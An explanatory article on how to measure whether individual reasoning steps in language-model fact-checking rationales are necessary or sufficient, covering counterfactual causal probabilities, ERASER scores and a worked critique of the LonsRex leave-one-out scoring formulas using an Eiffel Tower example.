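# Measuring the necessity and sufficiency of individual reasoning steps in language model fact verification

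## What does it mean for a step in a fact-check to be necessary or sufficient?

In automated fact verification, a computer program decides whether a statement is true. Older programs mostly returned only a label, such as real or fake. A large language model, the type of program behind today's chatbots, can also write out its reasons before giving the label, usually as a series of separate checks. Researchers can then ask whether the label depended on each check, and whether a few of the checks would have been enough.

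The *claim* is the statement being checked, which can be a single sentence or a whole news article. The *verdict* is the label the model gives it. Some researchers use two labels (real and fake, or true and false), and others use three (supported, refuted, and not enough information). The *rationale* is the text in which the model gives its reasons, and a *verification step* is one unit of that text that examines the claim from one angle. In *Are Rationales Necessary and Sufficient?*, a study of misinformation on social media, Wang, Miao and colleagues (2026) write a rationale as a sequence $e_1, \dots, e_L$ and report that it typically has more than ten steps.

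A model may check a claim against *evidence*, meaning documents or passages outside the rationale that bear on the claim, which a search component retrieves. Or it may work unaided, using only what it learned in training. Wang and colleagues chose the unaided setting, partly because systems that summarise retrieved evidence are limited by the quality of that evidence. But when an unaided model writes "records give 1889", it is drawing on its training and not on a retrieved record, so the reader has no source to compare the step with.

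When a language model reaches the verdict, it assigns a probability to every possible next word. The probability of the verdict word is the *verdict probability*. Researchers usually work with its natural logarithm, the *log-probability*, which is 0 when the probability is 1 and becomes more negative as the probability falls. Halving the probability always lowers the log-probability by about 0.69.

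A small invented claim will help to keep the ideas apart: "The Eiffel Tower, completed in 1899, is in Paris." The right verdict is false, because the builders finished in 1889. Suppose a model writes four steps before giving that verdict:

- $e_1$: Records give 1889 as the year of completion.
- $e_2$: The tower is in Paris.
- $e_3$: The sentence names no source.
- $e_4$: According to the claim, the Eiffel Tower dates from 1899 and is in Paris.

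A reader can easily see that $e_1$ provides the main support for the verdict and that $e_4$ adds nothing. It is harder to define "main support" precisely enough for a computer to measure it over hundreds of thousands of rationales.

### From logic to counterfactuals

In logic, X is sufficient for Y if X implies Y, and necessary for Y if Y implies X. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions* gives two examples: water is necessary for human life, and being born within the sound of the Bow Bells is, on the traditional definition, both necessary and sufficient for being a Cockney.

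In the tower example, a wrong date is sufficient for the claim to be false. It is not necessary in general, since a claim that put the tower in Lyon would also be false, whatever its date. But in another sense the wrong date was necessary here, because it is the claim's only error and the claim would have been true without it. This second sense is the one that matters for scoring steps. It relies on what philosophers call a counterfactual, a statement about what would have happened in a particular case if one thing had been different.

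Pearl (2019), in *Sufficient Causes*, traces the counterfactual idea of a necessary cause to Hume in 1748 and the distinction between necessary and sufficient causes to Mill in 1843. Attempts in the 1960s to formalise the distinction used conditional probabilities and then logical implication, both of which Pearl considers too crude to express counterfactuals. His standard example is a fire that breaks out when someone strikes a match. The match and the oxygen in the room are equally necessary, because there would be no fire if either were missing, but they differ in sufficiency. Striking a match in a room where nobody has struck one will very probably start a fire, since oxygen is almost always there. Supplying oxygen to a room that lacks it will almost never start one, since people rarely strike matches. The probability that either factor suffices is roughly the probability that the other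 is present.

Pearl had put these notions into formulas in 1999, and Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, restate them. Let $x$ mean that the possible cause is present and $y$ that the outcome occurs, with $x'$ and $y'$ for their absence. Write $y_x$ for "y would occur if x were present" and $y'_{x'}$ for "y would not occur if x were absent". The probability of necessity is then

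$$PN = P(y'_{x'} \mid x, y),$$

the probability that the outcome would have failed without the cause, given that both in fact occurred. The probability of sufficiency is

$$PS = P(y_x \mid x', y'),$$

the probability that the cause would have brought about the outcome, given that neither occurred. The probability of necessity and sufficiency has no condition attached:

$$PNS = P(y_x, y'_{x'}).$$

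It is the probability that the outcome follows the cause both ways, appearing when the cause is there and failing when it is not.

For the tower, let $x$ be the presence of $e_1$ in the rationale and $y$ the verdict "false". Among runs in which the model had $e_1$ and answered "false", PN is the share in which it would have answered otherwise without $e_1$. Among runs that lacked $e_1$ and ended in another verdict, PS is the share in which adding $e_1$ would have changed the verdict to "false". PN and PS can differ widely because they are shares of different sets of runs.

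How far is easiest to see in arithmetic, where nothing is uncertain. González and Nori (2024), in *Does Reasoning Emerge?*, took the whole numbers from 1 to 400 and treated divisibility by 3 as the cause and divisibility by 6 as the outcome. PN is 1: take any multiple of 6, remove its divisibility by 3, and it stops being a multiple of 6. PS is only 0.50. There are 267 numbers in the range that 3 does not divide, and making them divisible by 3 would produce a multiple of 6 only for the 134 that are even. Tian and Pearl give an identity that ties the quantities together,

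$$PNS = P(x,y)\,PN + P(x',y')\,PS,$$

and with these numbers it comes to $(66 + 134)/400 = 0.5$. That is exactly the share of even numbers, the ones for which divisibility by 3 settles the matter in both directions.

Outside arithmetic there is a catch, because nobody can observe the same case both with and without the cause. Tian and Pearl show that two assumptions get around it. *Exogeneity* means that the presence of the cause is unrelated to how the outcome would respond to it, as when a coin toss decides who receives a treatment. *Monotonicity* means that adding the cause never prevents the outcome. Under both, ordinary frequencies are enough:

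$$PNS = P(y|x) - P(y|x'), \qquad PN = \frac{P(y|x) - P(y|x')}{P(y|x)}, \qquad PS = \frac{P(y|x) - P(y|x')}{P(y'|x')}.$$

Suppose a researcher runs a model many times on the tower claim, tossing a coin each time to decide whether to include $e_1$ in the rationale. The model answers "false" in 90% of the runs with $e_1$ and 30% of the runs without it. Then PNS is 0.6, PN is 0.6/0.9, or about 0.67, and PS is 0.6/0.7, or about 0.86. The coin toss ensures exogeneity. Monotonicity is harder to justify, since a language model can respond to a sound step in odd ways, and a step like $e_2$, which confirms part of the claim, might well change the answer in some runs from "false" to something else. Without monotonicity, Tian and Pearl's bounds give ranges of 0.6 to 0.7 for PNS, 0.67 to 0.78 for PN, and 0.86 to 1 for PS. These ranges are narrow enough to be useful, but in other cases they can be too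 wide.

Even with perfect data, these probabilities can be wrong for an individual case. In *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation*, Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues (2026) imagine a bank that checks the credit of most male applicants but only 20% of women, and rejects everyone it does not check. Alice and Bob both have bad credit, and both are refused. The PN of bad credit for a refusal is 0.53 across all applicants, but when sex is taken into account, it is 0.18 for Alice and 0.90 for Bob. Likewise, a score for one step on one claim measures something different from an average over a dataset, which may not describe any of the claims in it.

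Alice's case has a second problem. The bank rejected her because of her sex and never looked at her credit. Yet PNS is higher for her credit (0.18) than for her sex (0.045), because if she had been a man, the bank would have checked her credit and she would have failed. Philosophers call this *pre-emption*, where one cause acts first and prevents another from producing the same effect. The same can happen in a rationale. If an early step settles the verdict but a later one would have settled it too, removing the early step doesn't change the verdict, so the early step seems to have had no effect.

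### ERASER's two scores

Today's step scores grew out of work on text classifiers, done before language models routinely wrote out their reasoning. In *ERASER*, DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019) assembled seven datasets in which people had marked the passages that justify each label. One of them is FEVER (Fact Extraction and VERification), where the task is to check claims against a collection of source texts. FEVER labels each claim as supported, refuted or not enough information, but DeYoung and colleagues kept only the supported and refuted claims. They use "rationale" to mean an excerpt from the input, so in a fact-checking task a rationale is a piece of the evidence, not text the model wrote.

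They proposed two scores. Let $m(x)_j$ be the probability that model $m$ gives to its predicted label $j$ on the full input $x$, and let $r$ be the excerpt. Then

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = m(x)_j - m(x \setminus r)_j, \qquad \text{sufficiency} = m(x)_j - m(r)_j.$$

Comprehensiveness is the fall in probability when the excerpt is removed, and a large fall is good because it means the excerpt mattered. Sufficiency is the fall when only the excerpt is kept, so a small fall is good. Suppose a model gives "refuted" a probability of 0.95 when it sees the tower claim with an encyclopedia passage. If deleting the sentence about 1889 lowers the probability to 0.30, comprehensiveness is 0.65. If that sentence alone gives 0.92, sufficiency is 0.03, so the sentence scores well on both measures.

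Carton, Rathore and Tan (2020), in *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales*, treat comprehensiveness as a synonym for necessity and reverse the sufficiency score so that higher is better. Comprehensiveness is only loosely related to the probability of necessity (PN), because it is a difference between two probabilities on one input, whereas PN is the probability of a counterfactual. Comprehensiveness also removes the whole excerpt at once, so it cannot show which sentence in a long excerpt affected the prediction.

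On FEVER, the two scores distinguished between methods that otherwise seem equally plausible. DeYoung and colleagues trained one classifier, ranked the input words by importance in several ways, and averaged each score over cutoffs from the top 1% of words to the top 50%. Random ordering gave a comprehensiveness of 0.034 and a sufficiency of 0.122. Ranking by the classifier's attention weights, which are often used to show which parts of the input a network uses, gave 0.037 and 0.122, almost the same as random order. LIME, which perturbs the input many times and fits a simple model to the results, did much better on both, with 0.212 and 0.014.

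Both scores measure an excerpt *for a given model*, so a low score may reflect a bad excerpt or a bad model, and the score alone is not enough to tell which. Carton and colleagues applied the scores to excerpts that people had chosen. For the FEVER claim that the album *No Way Out* came out in 1997, the annotator's excerpt scored 0.005 for sufficiency, on a scale where 1 is best, because it omitted the album's title. In a language-inference example, an annotator had marked the words "sits" and "laying", which are enough to show that two descriptions of a man conflict. Sufficiency was still only 0.002, because the classifier had not learned that people cannot do both at once. The model can also inflate a score. In a dataset of Wikipedia comments, a classifier that answered "no attack" by default made an empty excerpt look almost perfectly sufficient for that label.

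### Why "false" is cheaper than "true"

The tower claim has two parts, a date and a place. It is true only if both are true, and one wrong part is enough to make it false. So the same two checks play different roles depending on what they find:

| Claim | Right verdict | Role of the checks on date and place |
|---|---|---|
| Completed in 1889, is in Paris | true | Both necessary, neither sufficient alone |
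| Completed in 1899, is in Paris | false | The date check is necessary and sufficient, the place check is neither |
| Completed in 1899, is in Lyon | false | Either is sufficient, neither is necessary |

A good rationale for "false" can be a single step, but one for "true" needs a step for each part of the claim, so a rule that rewards small sufficient sets of steps would put rationales for "true" at an unfair disadvantage. "Not enough information" is even harder to handle because it depends on something the checker looked for and did not find, and there may be no sentence corresponding to that absence to delete.

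Wang and colleagues observe that people often need very few key facts to see that something is false. They also found a related problem in models, which tend to give "fake" as their final verdict when any single step concludes that the information is fake. One of their cases is a news article about coral reef bleaching that quotes the head of the United States' Coral Reef Watch Program and includes many figures. The reasoning model Qwen3-4B-Think rated most of the details plausible but flagged one, a statement that 99.7% of certain reefs had suffered severe losses, and ended up leaning towards fake. Another reasoning model, gpt-oss-120b, flagged the same figure and some informal wording, and also answered "likely fake".

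This reasoning is logically valid, since one false part makes the whole false, but it relies on each check being accurate. If a model makes twelve independent checks on a true article, with a 5% chance of wrongly finding an error in each, the chance of at least one false alarm is $1 - 0.95^{12}$, about 46%. Real checks are not independent, so the figure is only a guide, but it suggests how quickly adding checks can lead a model to label true articles "fake" often.

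This logical asymmetry holds whatever the deletion scores are, but it can't be inferred from raw scores if the model is biased towards one verdict. When Carton and colleagues deleted the marked evidence in FEVER, the model's confidence fell more for "refutes" than for "supports". They thought this could be because refuting evidence is harder to replace, or because the model tends to predict "supports" even without the evidence. To separate these explanations, they divided each score by the *null difference*, the fall in probability from the full input to an empty one. The two classes then scored about the same, and Carton and colleagues attributed the original gap to the model's bias.

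### Influence, truth and persuasion

A step can change the model's verdict, be true, or convince a reader, and these are separate properties. People easily confuse them because a good step like $e_1$ has all three. The other steps do not. $e_3$ is true, since the sentence names no source. It may push a model towards "false" if claims without sources were often false in its training data, and it might also sway a hasty reader. But it is no reason to think that this claim is false, because most true sentences about the Eiffel Tower name no source either. $e_2$ is indisputably true, but if anything it should count against the verdict.

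A false step can also lead to the right verdict. If we replace $e_1$ with "records give 1887 as the year of completion", the step is wrong, because work on the tower began in 1887. But it contradicts 1899 just as clearly, so a model that accepts it will still reach the right verdict. A score based only on the verdict can't detect the error.

Something similar seems to have happened in the coral example. Wang and colleagues' own fine-tuned model, LonsRex-4B, answered "real". One of its steps confirmed a quotation by matching it to the mass bleaching of 2016–2017. But the article compares the bleaching it describes with a record set in 2017, so it must be about a later event. The step supports the model's answer but identifies the wrong event, and few readers would notice the error in fluent, well-organised prose.

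DeYoung and colleagues call a rationale *plausible* if people find it agreeable, and *faithful* if it reflects what the model actually relied on. Their results for a film review classifier that was nearly always right show that a more plausible explanation can be less faithful, though they didn't test this classifier on fact-checking. Ranking words by attention agreed better with the passages that people had marked (0.417 on a measure where 1 is perfect agreement, against 0.280 for LIME), but deleting the words LIME picked hurt the prediction more (0.187 against 0.129). DeYoung and colleagues didn't claim that their scores settle how to measure faithfulness, which they called an open question.

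### Sufficient, but together with what?

One could object that $e_1$ is not sufficient for any verdict by itself, because "Records give 1889 as the year of completion" can only show that a claim is false if there is a claim to compare it with. If the claim dates the tower to 1889, the same step supports the verdict "true".

Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith (2020), in *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales*, made this objection in general form about free-text rationales. They criticized a two-stage design in which one model writes a rationale and a second predicts the answer from the rationale alone. The design is appealing because the second model cannot use anything else, which makes the rationale faithful by construction, or nearly so. But it works only if the rationale is enough without the question. That is a reasonable assumption for tasks where a passage of the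 input contains the answer, because people can often give the right label from the excerpt. It is less reasonable for free-text explanations, because people who write them assume that the reader has seen the question.

Their example comes from a test of common sense, where the question is what people are trying to do while eating a hamburger with friends, and the options are "have fun", "tasty" and "indigestion". The human explanation is "Usually a hamburger with friends indicates a good time." Without the question, the second model has to pick the option that goes best with a remark about hamburgers, which is a different task from the original. They also cite the explanation "A woman is not a person" from a language-inference dataset, which could lead to opposite labels depending on the sentences it accompanies.

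Wiegreffe and colleagues measured how much this matters by training versions of T5, a language model with 220 million parameters, on rationales that people had written. One version received only the rationale (with the answer options, where the task had them), and the other also received the question. On the first release of the common-sense dataset, accuracy was 84.84% without the question and 90.42% with it. On the later release, which has five options instead of three, it rose from 68.63% to 80.84%. The gain on language inference was only about one point, from 97.67% to 98.72%. They think this is because the people who wrote those explanations were told to make them self-contained. Since people wrote all the rationales, the gap can't be due to badly written machine text. Neither dataset is about fact verification, but the argument carries over fairly easily because verification steps are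 rarely self-contained. For example, a step that begins "This figure is too high" is useless without the figure.

Sufficiency is best defined relative to the claim. A small set of steps is sufficient if the claim and those steps together support the verdict about as well as the claim and the full rationale do. Carton and colleagues' version of FEVER already counts the claim as part of every excerpt. Wang and colleagues also keep the claim in the prompt, both when they delete a step and when they test a few steps without the rest.

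This solves Wiegreffe and colleagues' problem but creates another, because the claim can also prompt the model to answer from memory. The Eiffel Tower is famous, so many models can answer "false" without a rationale. If a model gives that verdict a probability of 0.95 from the claim alone, almost any set of steps will look sufficient. Deleting $e_1$ will barely lower the probability, so $e_1$ will look unnecessary, although it is the only step that refutes the claim.

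## How is a step scored by removing it?

The most direct way to measure how far a verdict depends on a step is to delete the step, keep everything else, and see how much the verdict's probability changes. Researchers call this *leave-one-out* scoring. Wang and colleagues built LonsRex, their method for choosing training rationales, on it. They call the change the *contribution* of the step, written Δ, and define it in equation 2 of their paper:

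$$\Delta_l = \log P_\theta(\hat{y} \mid x, E) - \log P_\theta(\hat{y} \mid x, E_{\setminus l}).$$

Here $x$ is the claim, $E$ the full rationale, $E_{\setminus l}$ the rationale without step $l$, and $\hat{y}$ the verdict that came with the rationale. The *scoring model* $\theta$ supplies the probabilities. It can be different from the *generator*, the model that wrote the rationale.

To compute Δ, a program joins the claim, the steps and the verdict into one text and runs the scoring model over it once, which is called a *forward pass*. The model generates no new text, and the program reads off the probability the model gives the verdict at its position in the text. A second forward pass, with step $l$ removed from the text, gives the second term.

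Suppose the scoring model gives "false" a probability of 0.90 when it sees all four steps of the Eiffel Tower rationale. Deleting the steps one at a time might give these results:

| Deleted step | P("false") without it | Δ |
|---|---|---|
| $e_1$: records give 1889 | 0.60 | 0.405 |
| $e_2$: the tower is in Paris | 0.92 | −0.022 |
| $e_3$: the sentence names no source | 0.88 | 0.022 |
| $e_4$: restates the claim | 0.90 | 0 |

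A difference between two logarithms is the logarithm of a ratio, so the 0.405 for $e_1$ means that the verdict is 1.5 times as probable with the step as without it. DeYoung and colleagues' comprehensiveness subtracts the probabilities themselves, which gives 0.30 here. If the verdict's probability instead fell from 0.09 to 0.06, Δ would still be 0.405, but comprehensiveness would be only 0.03.

Taking logarithms also limits how low a step can score. No probability can exceed 1, so when the full rationale gives 0.90, the lowest possible Δ is $\ln 0.90$, about −0.105. Δ has no upper limit. Changes near certainty barely affect Δ. For example, a fall from 0.999 to 0.99 gives a Δ of only 0.009, although the chance of a different verdict has risen tenfold.

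Wang and colleagues sometimes describe the edit as "masking" a step and sometimes as removing it. Masking usually leaves a gap or a placeholder, while removal, which their formula describes, closes up the text. Because steps often refer back to earlier ones, removing a step can leave later steps referring to something that is no longer there. *Stepwise Perplexity-Guided Refinement for Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025), a study of pruning unimportant steps from reasoning examples and training data, warns that deletion can disrupt the coherence of what remains. Some of Δ may therefore measure this disruption rather than the loss of the step's reasoning.

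Some evidence suggests that single deletions predict the effect of deleting several steps together. Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, ranked pieces of a model's reasoning by deleting them one at a time. They then deleted the top-ranked pieces together, up to 20% of the preceding text units, and measured how far the log-probability of the later text fell. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the area under the curve was 231 for one model with eight billion parameters. A rival method, which compares the model's probabilities for every possible next word, scored 196. Prompting the model to rank its own steps scored 89, or 107 with a worked example in the prompt. The test favours deletion because it consists of deletions, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that a model's own ranking of its steps is a poor substitute.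 The pattern was much the same on harder mathematics, logic puzzles and general knowledge, but the paper didn't test fact verification.

### Averaging the contributions

LonsRex has to choose between whole rationales, so it needs to turn the Δ values into one number. Wang and colleagues start with a *necessity score*, the average contribution, with negative averages set to zero (equation 5):

$$s_{\text{nec}} = \max\Big(0, \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\Delta_l\Big).$$

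For the tower, the average Δ is $(0.405 - 0.022 + 0.022 + 0)/4$, or about 0.101. The score is this average multiplied by one minus the share of steps whose Δ is below the threshold ζ = 0 (equation 4 gives the share and equation 6 the score). One of the four tower steps has a negative Δ, so the score is $0.101 \times 0.75$, or about 0.076.

Step $e_2$ triggers the penalty, though it is true and checks one of the claim's two parts. The useless restatement, $e_4$, does not trigger it, because its Δ is exactly zero. This is odd, since Wang and colleagues describe a Δ near zero as a sign of redundancy. The restatement still lowers the score by adding to the number of steps in the average. If $e_4$ were dropped and the other contributions stayed the same, the average would be 0.135 and the necessity score 0.090.

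The penalty on $e_2$ could extend to other steps. When the verdict is "fake", any step confirming part of the claim is likely to shift the prediction away from that verdict. A careful rationale that includes what the claim got right would then score lower than a one-sided rationale.

If the threshold is exactly zero, small rounding errors can change the sign of a contribution that should be zero and so change how the step is counted. Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024), in *AttriBoT*, used the same leave-one-out formula to score the passages a model consults when answering questions, and got slightly different values from two mathematically equivalent computations. If rounding changed the Δ of $e_4$ from 0 to −0.0001, half the tower steps would count as unnecessary, and the necessity score would drop by a third, to 0.051. This could happen often in LonsRex's data, where most contributions are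 close to zero. A threshold slightly below zero would avoid counting most of this noise.

The average also hides how the contributions are spread. One step with a Δ of 0.40 and three with a Δ of zero have the same average as four steps with a Δ of 0.10 each, and the penalty applies to neither rationale. Wang and colleagues want to favour rationales whose steps are "consistently important", but these two rationales get the same necessity score. Only the sufficiency score could separate them in the formula.

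### The sufficiency formulas

Wang and colleagues call a rationale unnecessary if a high proportion of its steps are useless, and insufficient if a low proportion are useful. If every step is either useless or useful, these conditions are the same. In practice, a test of the best few steps separates necessity from sufficiency. The program ranks the steps by Δ, keeps the top κ, and runs the scoring model again on only the claim and those steps to get the verdict's probability.

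In their preliminary analysis, they count the κ steps as sufficient if (equation 3)

$$\log P_\theta(\hat{y} \mid x, E_{\text{top-}\kappa}) \ge (1 - \epsilon)\log P_\theta(\hat{y} \mid x, E), \qquad \epsilon = 0.01.$$

The factor of 0.99 requires a subset to do slightly better than the full rationale, although it looks like a 1% tolerance for doing slightly worse. Log-probabilities are negative, so multiplying one by 0.99 moves it up, towards zero. For the tower, $\ln 0.90$ is −0.1054, and 0.99 times that is −0.1043, which corresponds to a probability of 0.901, compared with 0.90 for the full rationale.

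The extra margin is small, never more than about 0.4 percentage points, but it makes the full rationale fail its own test unless the verdict's probability is exactly 1. A rationale can therefore pass only if deleting some of its steps raises that probability. The tower rationale passes with $e_1$, $e_3$ and $e_4$, because dropping $e_2$ raises the probability to 0.92. A rationale whose steps are all indispensable would fail at every value of κ. Replacing $1 - \epsilon$ with $1 + \epsilon$ would lower the threshold to 0.899, and applying the 1% to the probability itself would lower it to 0.891. If Wang and colleagues ran the test as printed, their count of sufficient rationales is probably too low.

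The score they use for selecting data has no tolerance. It fixes κ at 3 and takes the difference (equation 7):

$$s_{\text{suf}} = \log P_\theta(\hat{y} \mid x, E_{\text{top-3}}) - \log P_\theta(\hat{y} \mid x, E).$$

The three highest-ranked tower steps are again $e_1$, $e_3$ and $e_4$, so $s_{\text{suf}}$ is $\ln(0.92/0.90)$, about 0.022. The *self-attribution score* then combines the two parts (equation 8):

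$$\phi_s = s_{\text{nec}} \times (1 - s_{\text{suf}}).$$

For the tower it comes to $0.076 \times 0.978$, about 0.074. So the rationale loses a little because its best three steps support the verdict *well*. To see how this works more generally, take longer rationales that all have a necessity score of 0.076 and give the verdict a probability of 0.90 in full, but whose top three steps differ in strength:

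| P(verdict) from the top three steps | $s_{\text{suf}}$ | $1 - s_{\text{suf}}$ | $\phi_s$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.92 | 0.022 | 0.978 | 0.074 |
| 0.90 | 0 | 1 | 0.076 |
| 0.50 | −0.588 | 1.588 | 0.121 |
| 0.30 | −1.099 | 2.099 | 0.160 |

In the last row, the three best steps leave the model leaning towards the opposite verdict, and that rationale scores more than twice as high as the first.

It is unclear whether the sign of equation 8 is intended, because the paper describes two conflicting aims for the sufficiency score. Wang and colleagues introduce the score by saying that a good rationale should contain "a compact subset of steps that alone can support the prediction", which would make the sign wrong. But the sign is right if the aim is to discourage "easily compressible verification processes", as they say straight after equation 8. Their explanation of equation 7 fits this second aim,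 since they take a high $s_{\text{suf}}$ as evidence that the remaining steps may be redundant.

Equation 8 also doesn't single out a short, complete rationale with no unnecessary steps, an ideal that might otherwise reconcile the two. A rationale with three steps or fewer always has an $s_{\text{suf}}$ of zero, because its top three steps are the whole rationale. A ten-step rationale with seven steps that contribute nothing also has an $s_{\text{suf}}$ of about zero. For a given necessity score, the formula therefore rates these two rationales about the same, and gives a better score to a ten-step rationale that needs most of its steps.

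That preference is easier to defend when the verdict is "real". A claim with eight parts needs eight checks, so a rule based on finding three sufficient steps would penalise a complete rationale. But when a fake claim has one decisive error, readers usually want a short refutation, which gets no bonus.

The effect is also lopsided in size. With a full-rationale probability of 0.90, $s_{\text{suf}}$ can't exceed 0.105, so the penalty for having a sufficient subset is at most about a tenth, while the bonus for lacking one has no upper limit. If the scoring model assigns the verdict a probability below about 0.37 even with the full rationale, $s_{\text{suf}}$ can exceed 1 and make $\phi_s$ negative. This can happen when the scoring model is less confident in the verdict than the separate model that wrote the rationale.

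The result also depends on whether a program adds or averages the log-probabilities of the verdict's *tokens*, the words or pieces of words that a model processes as single units. Wang and colleagues call their metric "perplexity-based". Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token, so for a one-token verdict, Δ is the logarithm of the ratio between two perplexities. But in LonsRex the models write the verdict inside a formatting command, which takes several tokens. Wei and colleagues average, so that long and short pieces of text are comparable. If the verdict takes five tokens and only one of them is uncertain, averaging instead of adding divides every Δ by five, which leaves the ranking of the steps unchanged. But it also divides $s_{\text{suf}}$ by five. Since equation 8 subtracts $s_{\text{suf}}$ from a fixed 1, the factor in the table's last row shrinks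 from 2.10 to 1.22, and this kind of change can reverse the ranking of two rationales.

Reversing the subtraction in equation 7, to match DeYoung and colleagues' sufficiency score, would serve the first aim. The factor would then be 1.022 for the first row of the table and 0.412 for the third. The code would show which version produced LonsRex's training data. The paper has a "Code" link and mentions a repository, but web searches do not find one.

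Other researchers who combine the two ideas reward sufficiency. *SelfCite* (2025), a method for training models to cite sentences from a source text, adds the *probability drop* when the cited sentences are deleted to the *probability hold* when only they remain. The term for the full text cancels, leaving the log-probability of the response given only the cited sentences minus its log-probability given the rest of the text. *The Why Behind the Action* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the same sum to find which sentences led an AI agent (a model that acts through tools and keeps a memory) to a particular action.

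In the tower example, suppose the claim and $e_1$ alone give "false" a probability of 0.85. The drop for $e_1$ is 0.405 and the hold is $\ln(0.85/0.90)$, or −0.057, so the sum is 0.348. If the claim and $e_4$ alone give 0.55, then $e_4$ has a drop of 0 and a hold of −0.492, so its sum is −0.492, far below that of $e_1$. The sum separates a decisive step from a restatement more sharply than Δ does. But *SelfCite* and Qian and colleagues look for the passages that best support an output, and redundancy in the rest does not matter for that purpose. LonsRex judges the whole rationale, including the rest, and neither of the other methods has been used to test fact-checking rationales.

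### What the scoring costs

For a rationale with $L$ steps, the self-attribution score takes $L + 2$ forward passes: one with the full rationale, one for each deleted step, and one with the top three steps. The last pass has to run after the others because ranking the steps requires all their contributions. Finding the smallest sufficient κ, as in the preliminary analysis, takes up to $L - 1$ passes over subsets instead of one.

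Wang and colleagues generated 948,000 rationales, of which 598,000 reached the correct verdict. Scoring the correct ones would take about 7.2 million passes if each had ten steps, and most have more. This much computation is manageable mainly because the scoring model doesn't have to generate text and can be small. For instance, they show contributions computed while preparing data for a model with four billion parameters, whereas one of their generators has 235 billion.

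Much of the computation is also repeated. When a program deletes step 8, the text before it doesn't change, so neither do the model's internal calculations for that text. Liu and colleagues store these calculations and reuse them. For twelve steps of equal length, the deletion passes then process a total of 66 steps instead of 132. In theory this halves the computation, and in their question-answering experiments it made scoring about 1.6 times as fast. The speedup should be larger when the claim is a long news article, because the claim comes before the steps and every pass can reuse its calculations.

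They also tried replacing a large model with a small one from the same family. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several Wikipedia pages, scores from an 8-billion-parameter model correlated at 0.94 with those from a 70-billion-parameter model, and scores from a 1-billion-parameter model correlated at 0.88. These scores were for source passages, with the large model's answer held fixed. The agreement could be weaker for rationales, because a verification step may draw on knowledge that the small model lacks.

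A pass with one step deleted gives the new probability of every later step as well as of the verdict. LonsRex doesn't use the later steps' probabilities. Suppose the tower rationale had a fifth step, "So the year in the claim is wrong." With that sentence still in the text, deleting $e_1$ might hardly affect the verdict, but it would make the fifth step much less probable. Wei and colleagues record all these changes to estimate how much each piece of text influences every later piece. The number of passes this takes grows only in proportion to the number of pieces.

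*Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (2026), a paper on training small reasoning models, follows such links backwards. It finds the sentence whose removal raises the answer's perplexity most, then the earlier sentence that matters most to that one, and so on until it reaches the source text. For the five-step tower rationale, this could lead from the verdict to the fifth step and then to $e_1$, which a score based only on the verdict might miss.

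### Where one step ends and the next begins

All these formulas assume that someone has already divided the rationale into steps. Wang and colleagues describe a step as analysing the claim from a specific perspective, but they give no rule for finding its boundaries. Their coral reef example shows why one is needed. In it, LonsRex-4B wrote a numbered list in which each item has a heading, a few lines of checking, and a line such as "Verdict: Real". If a step is a whole item, deleting it removes both the reason and its conclusion. If a step is a line, "Verdict: Real" becomes its own step, and it may well have a high Δ because it strongly suggests the final answer without giving a reason for it, which is called *answer leakage*.

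Other researchers draw the boundaries between steps differently. *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* treats each sentence as a step. Wei and colleagues let the user decide where to draw them. *Segment-Level Attribution for Selective Learning of Long Reasoning Traces* (2026) splits a model's reasoning wherever it changes direction with a word such as "Wait" or "Alternatively", so a segment can run to many sentences. This suits the long, meandering text of reasoning models better than numbered lists, which may never contain such words. Qian and colleagues first find the messages, tool results or memories that most raised the probability of the agent's action when they entered the record, then score the sentences within them.

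Moving the boundary between steps can change $\phi_s$ considerably, even when the text stays the same. Suppose we treat $e_2$ and $e_3$ as one step, "The tower is in Paris. The sentence names no source." Their contributions were −0.022 and 0.022, so deleting both might leave the probability at 0.90, for a joint Δ of zero. The three remaining steps would then have contributions of 0.405, 0 and 0, which raises the average to 0.135. There is no negative step to penalise, and the top three steps are the entire rationale, so $\phi_s$ would be 0.135 instead of 0.074. Splitting a step can lower the score. If $e_4$ became two steps, each with a Δ of zero, the necessity score would fall from 0.076 to 0.065.

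The LonsRex score depends on where the boundaries between steps are drawn, even when the steps' contributions add up exactly. In the merged example, the joint contribution is the sum of the two separate ones, but $\phi_s$ still nearly doubles because the formula divides by the number of steps and counts how many are negative. On HotpotQA, Liu and colleagues found that the score for deleting a whole paragraph closely matched the sum of the scores for deleting its sentences one by one, with a correlation of 0.97. Scores for steps in a rationale may not add up as closely, because the steps often repeat or build on each other.

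The fixed κ of 3 adds to the problem, because three numbered items may make up most of a rationale while three sentences may be less than a tenth of it. With sentence-sized steps, the top three will more often fall short of the full rationale, and equation 8 as printed gives a higher score for that shortfall. Comparing $\phi_s$ between two generators is therefore fair only if both write steps of similar size or the program splits their text by the same rule. Even a shared rule such as "one paragraph, one step" would favour the generator whose paragraph breaks happen to suit the formula.

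## How is credit shared among steps that overlap?

Leave-one-out scoring gives misleading results when the effect of a step depends on which other steps are present.

Suppose the model adds a fifth step, $f$, to its Eiffel Tower rationale: "The tower opened for the World's Fair of 1889." Like $e_1$, it shows that the date in the claim is wrong. The scoring model gives the verdict "false" a probability of 0.6 with neither step, and 0.9 with either or both. Deleting $e_1$ leaves $f$ in place, so the probability stays at 0.9 and Δ is zero. Deleting $f$ also gives zero, so by this measure the only two steps that refute the claim contribute nothing.

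If the other contributions stay the same, the five Δ values almost cancel out, and the rationale's self-attribution score falls from 0.074 to less than 0.001, about as low as the score of a rationale that doesn't refute the claim. A small penalty would make sense because Wang and colleagues want to avoid redundant steps, but the new step is true and relevant, and many human fact-checkers would welcome it as corroboration.

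Overlap can also distort the ranking of steps. In a longer rationale, three minor remarks with tiny positive contributions can rank above both $e_1$ and $f$. The top three steps then give the verdict a probability of only about 0.6, so the rationale looks insufficient even though $e_1$ and $f$ are each sufficient on their own.

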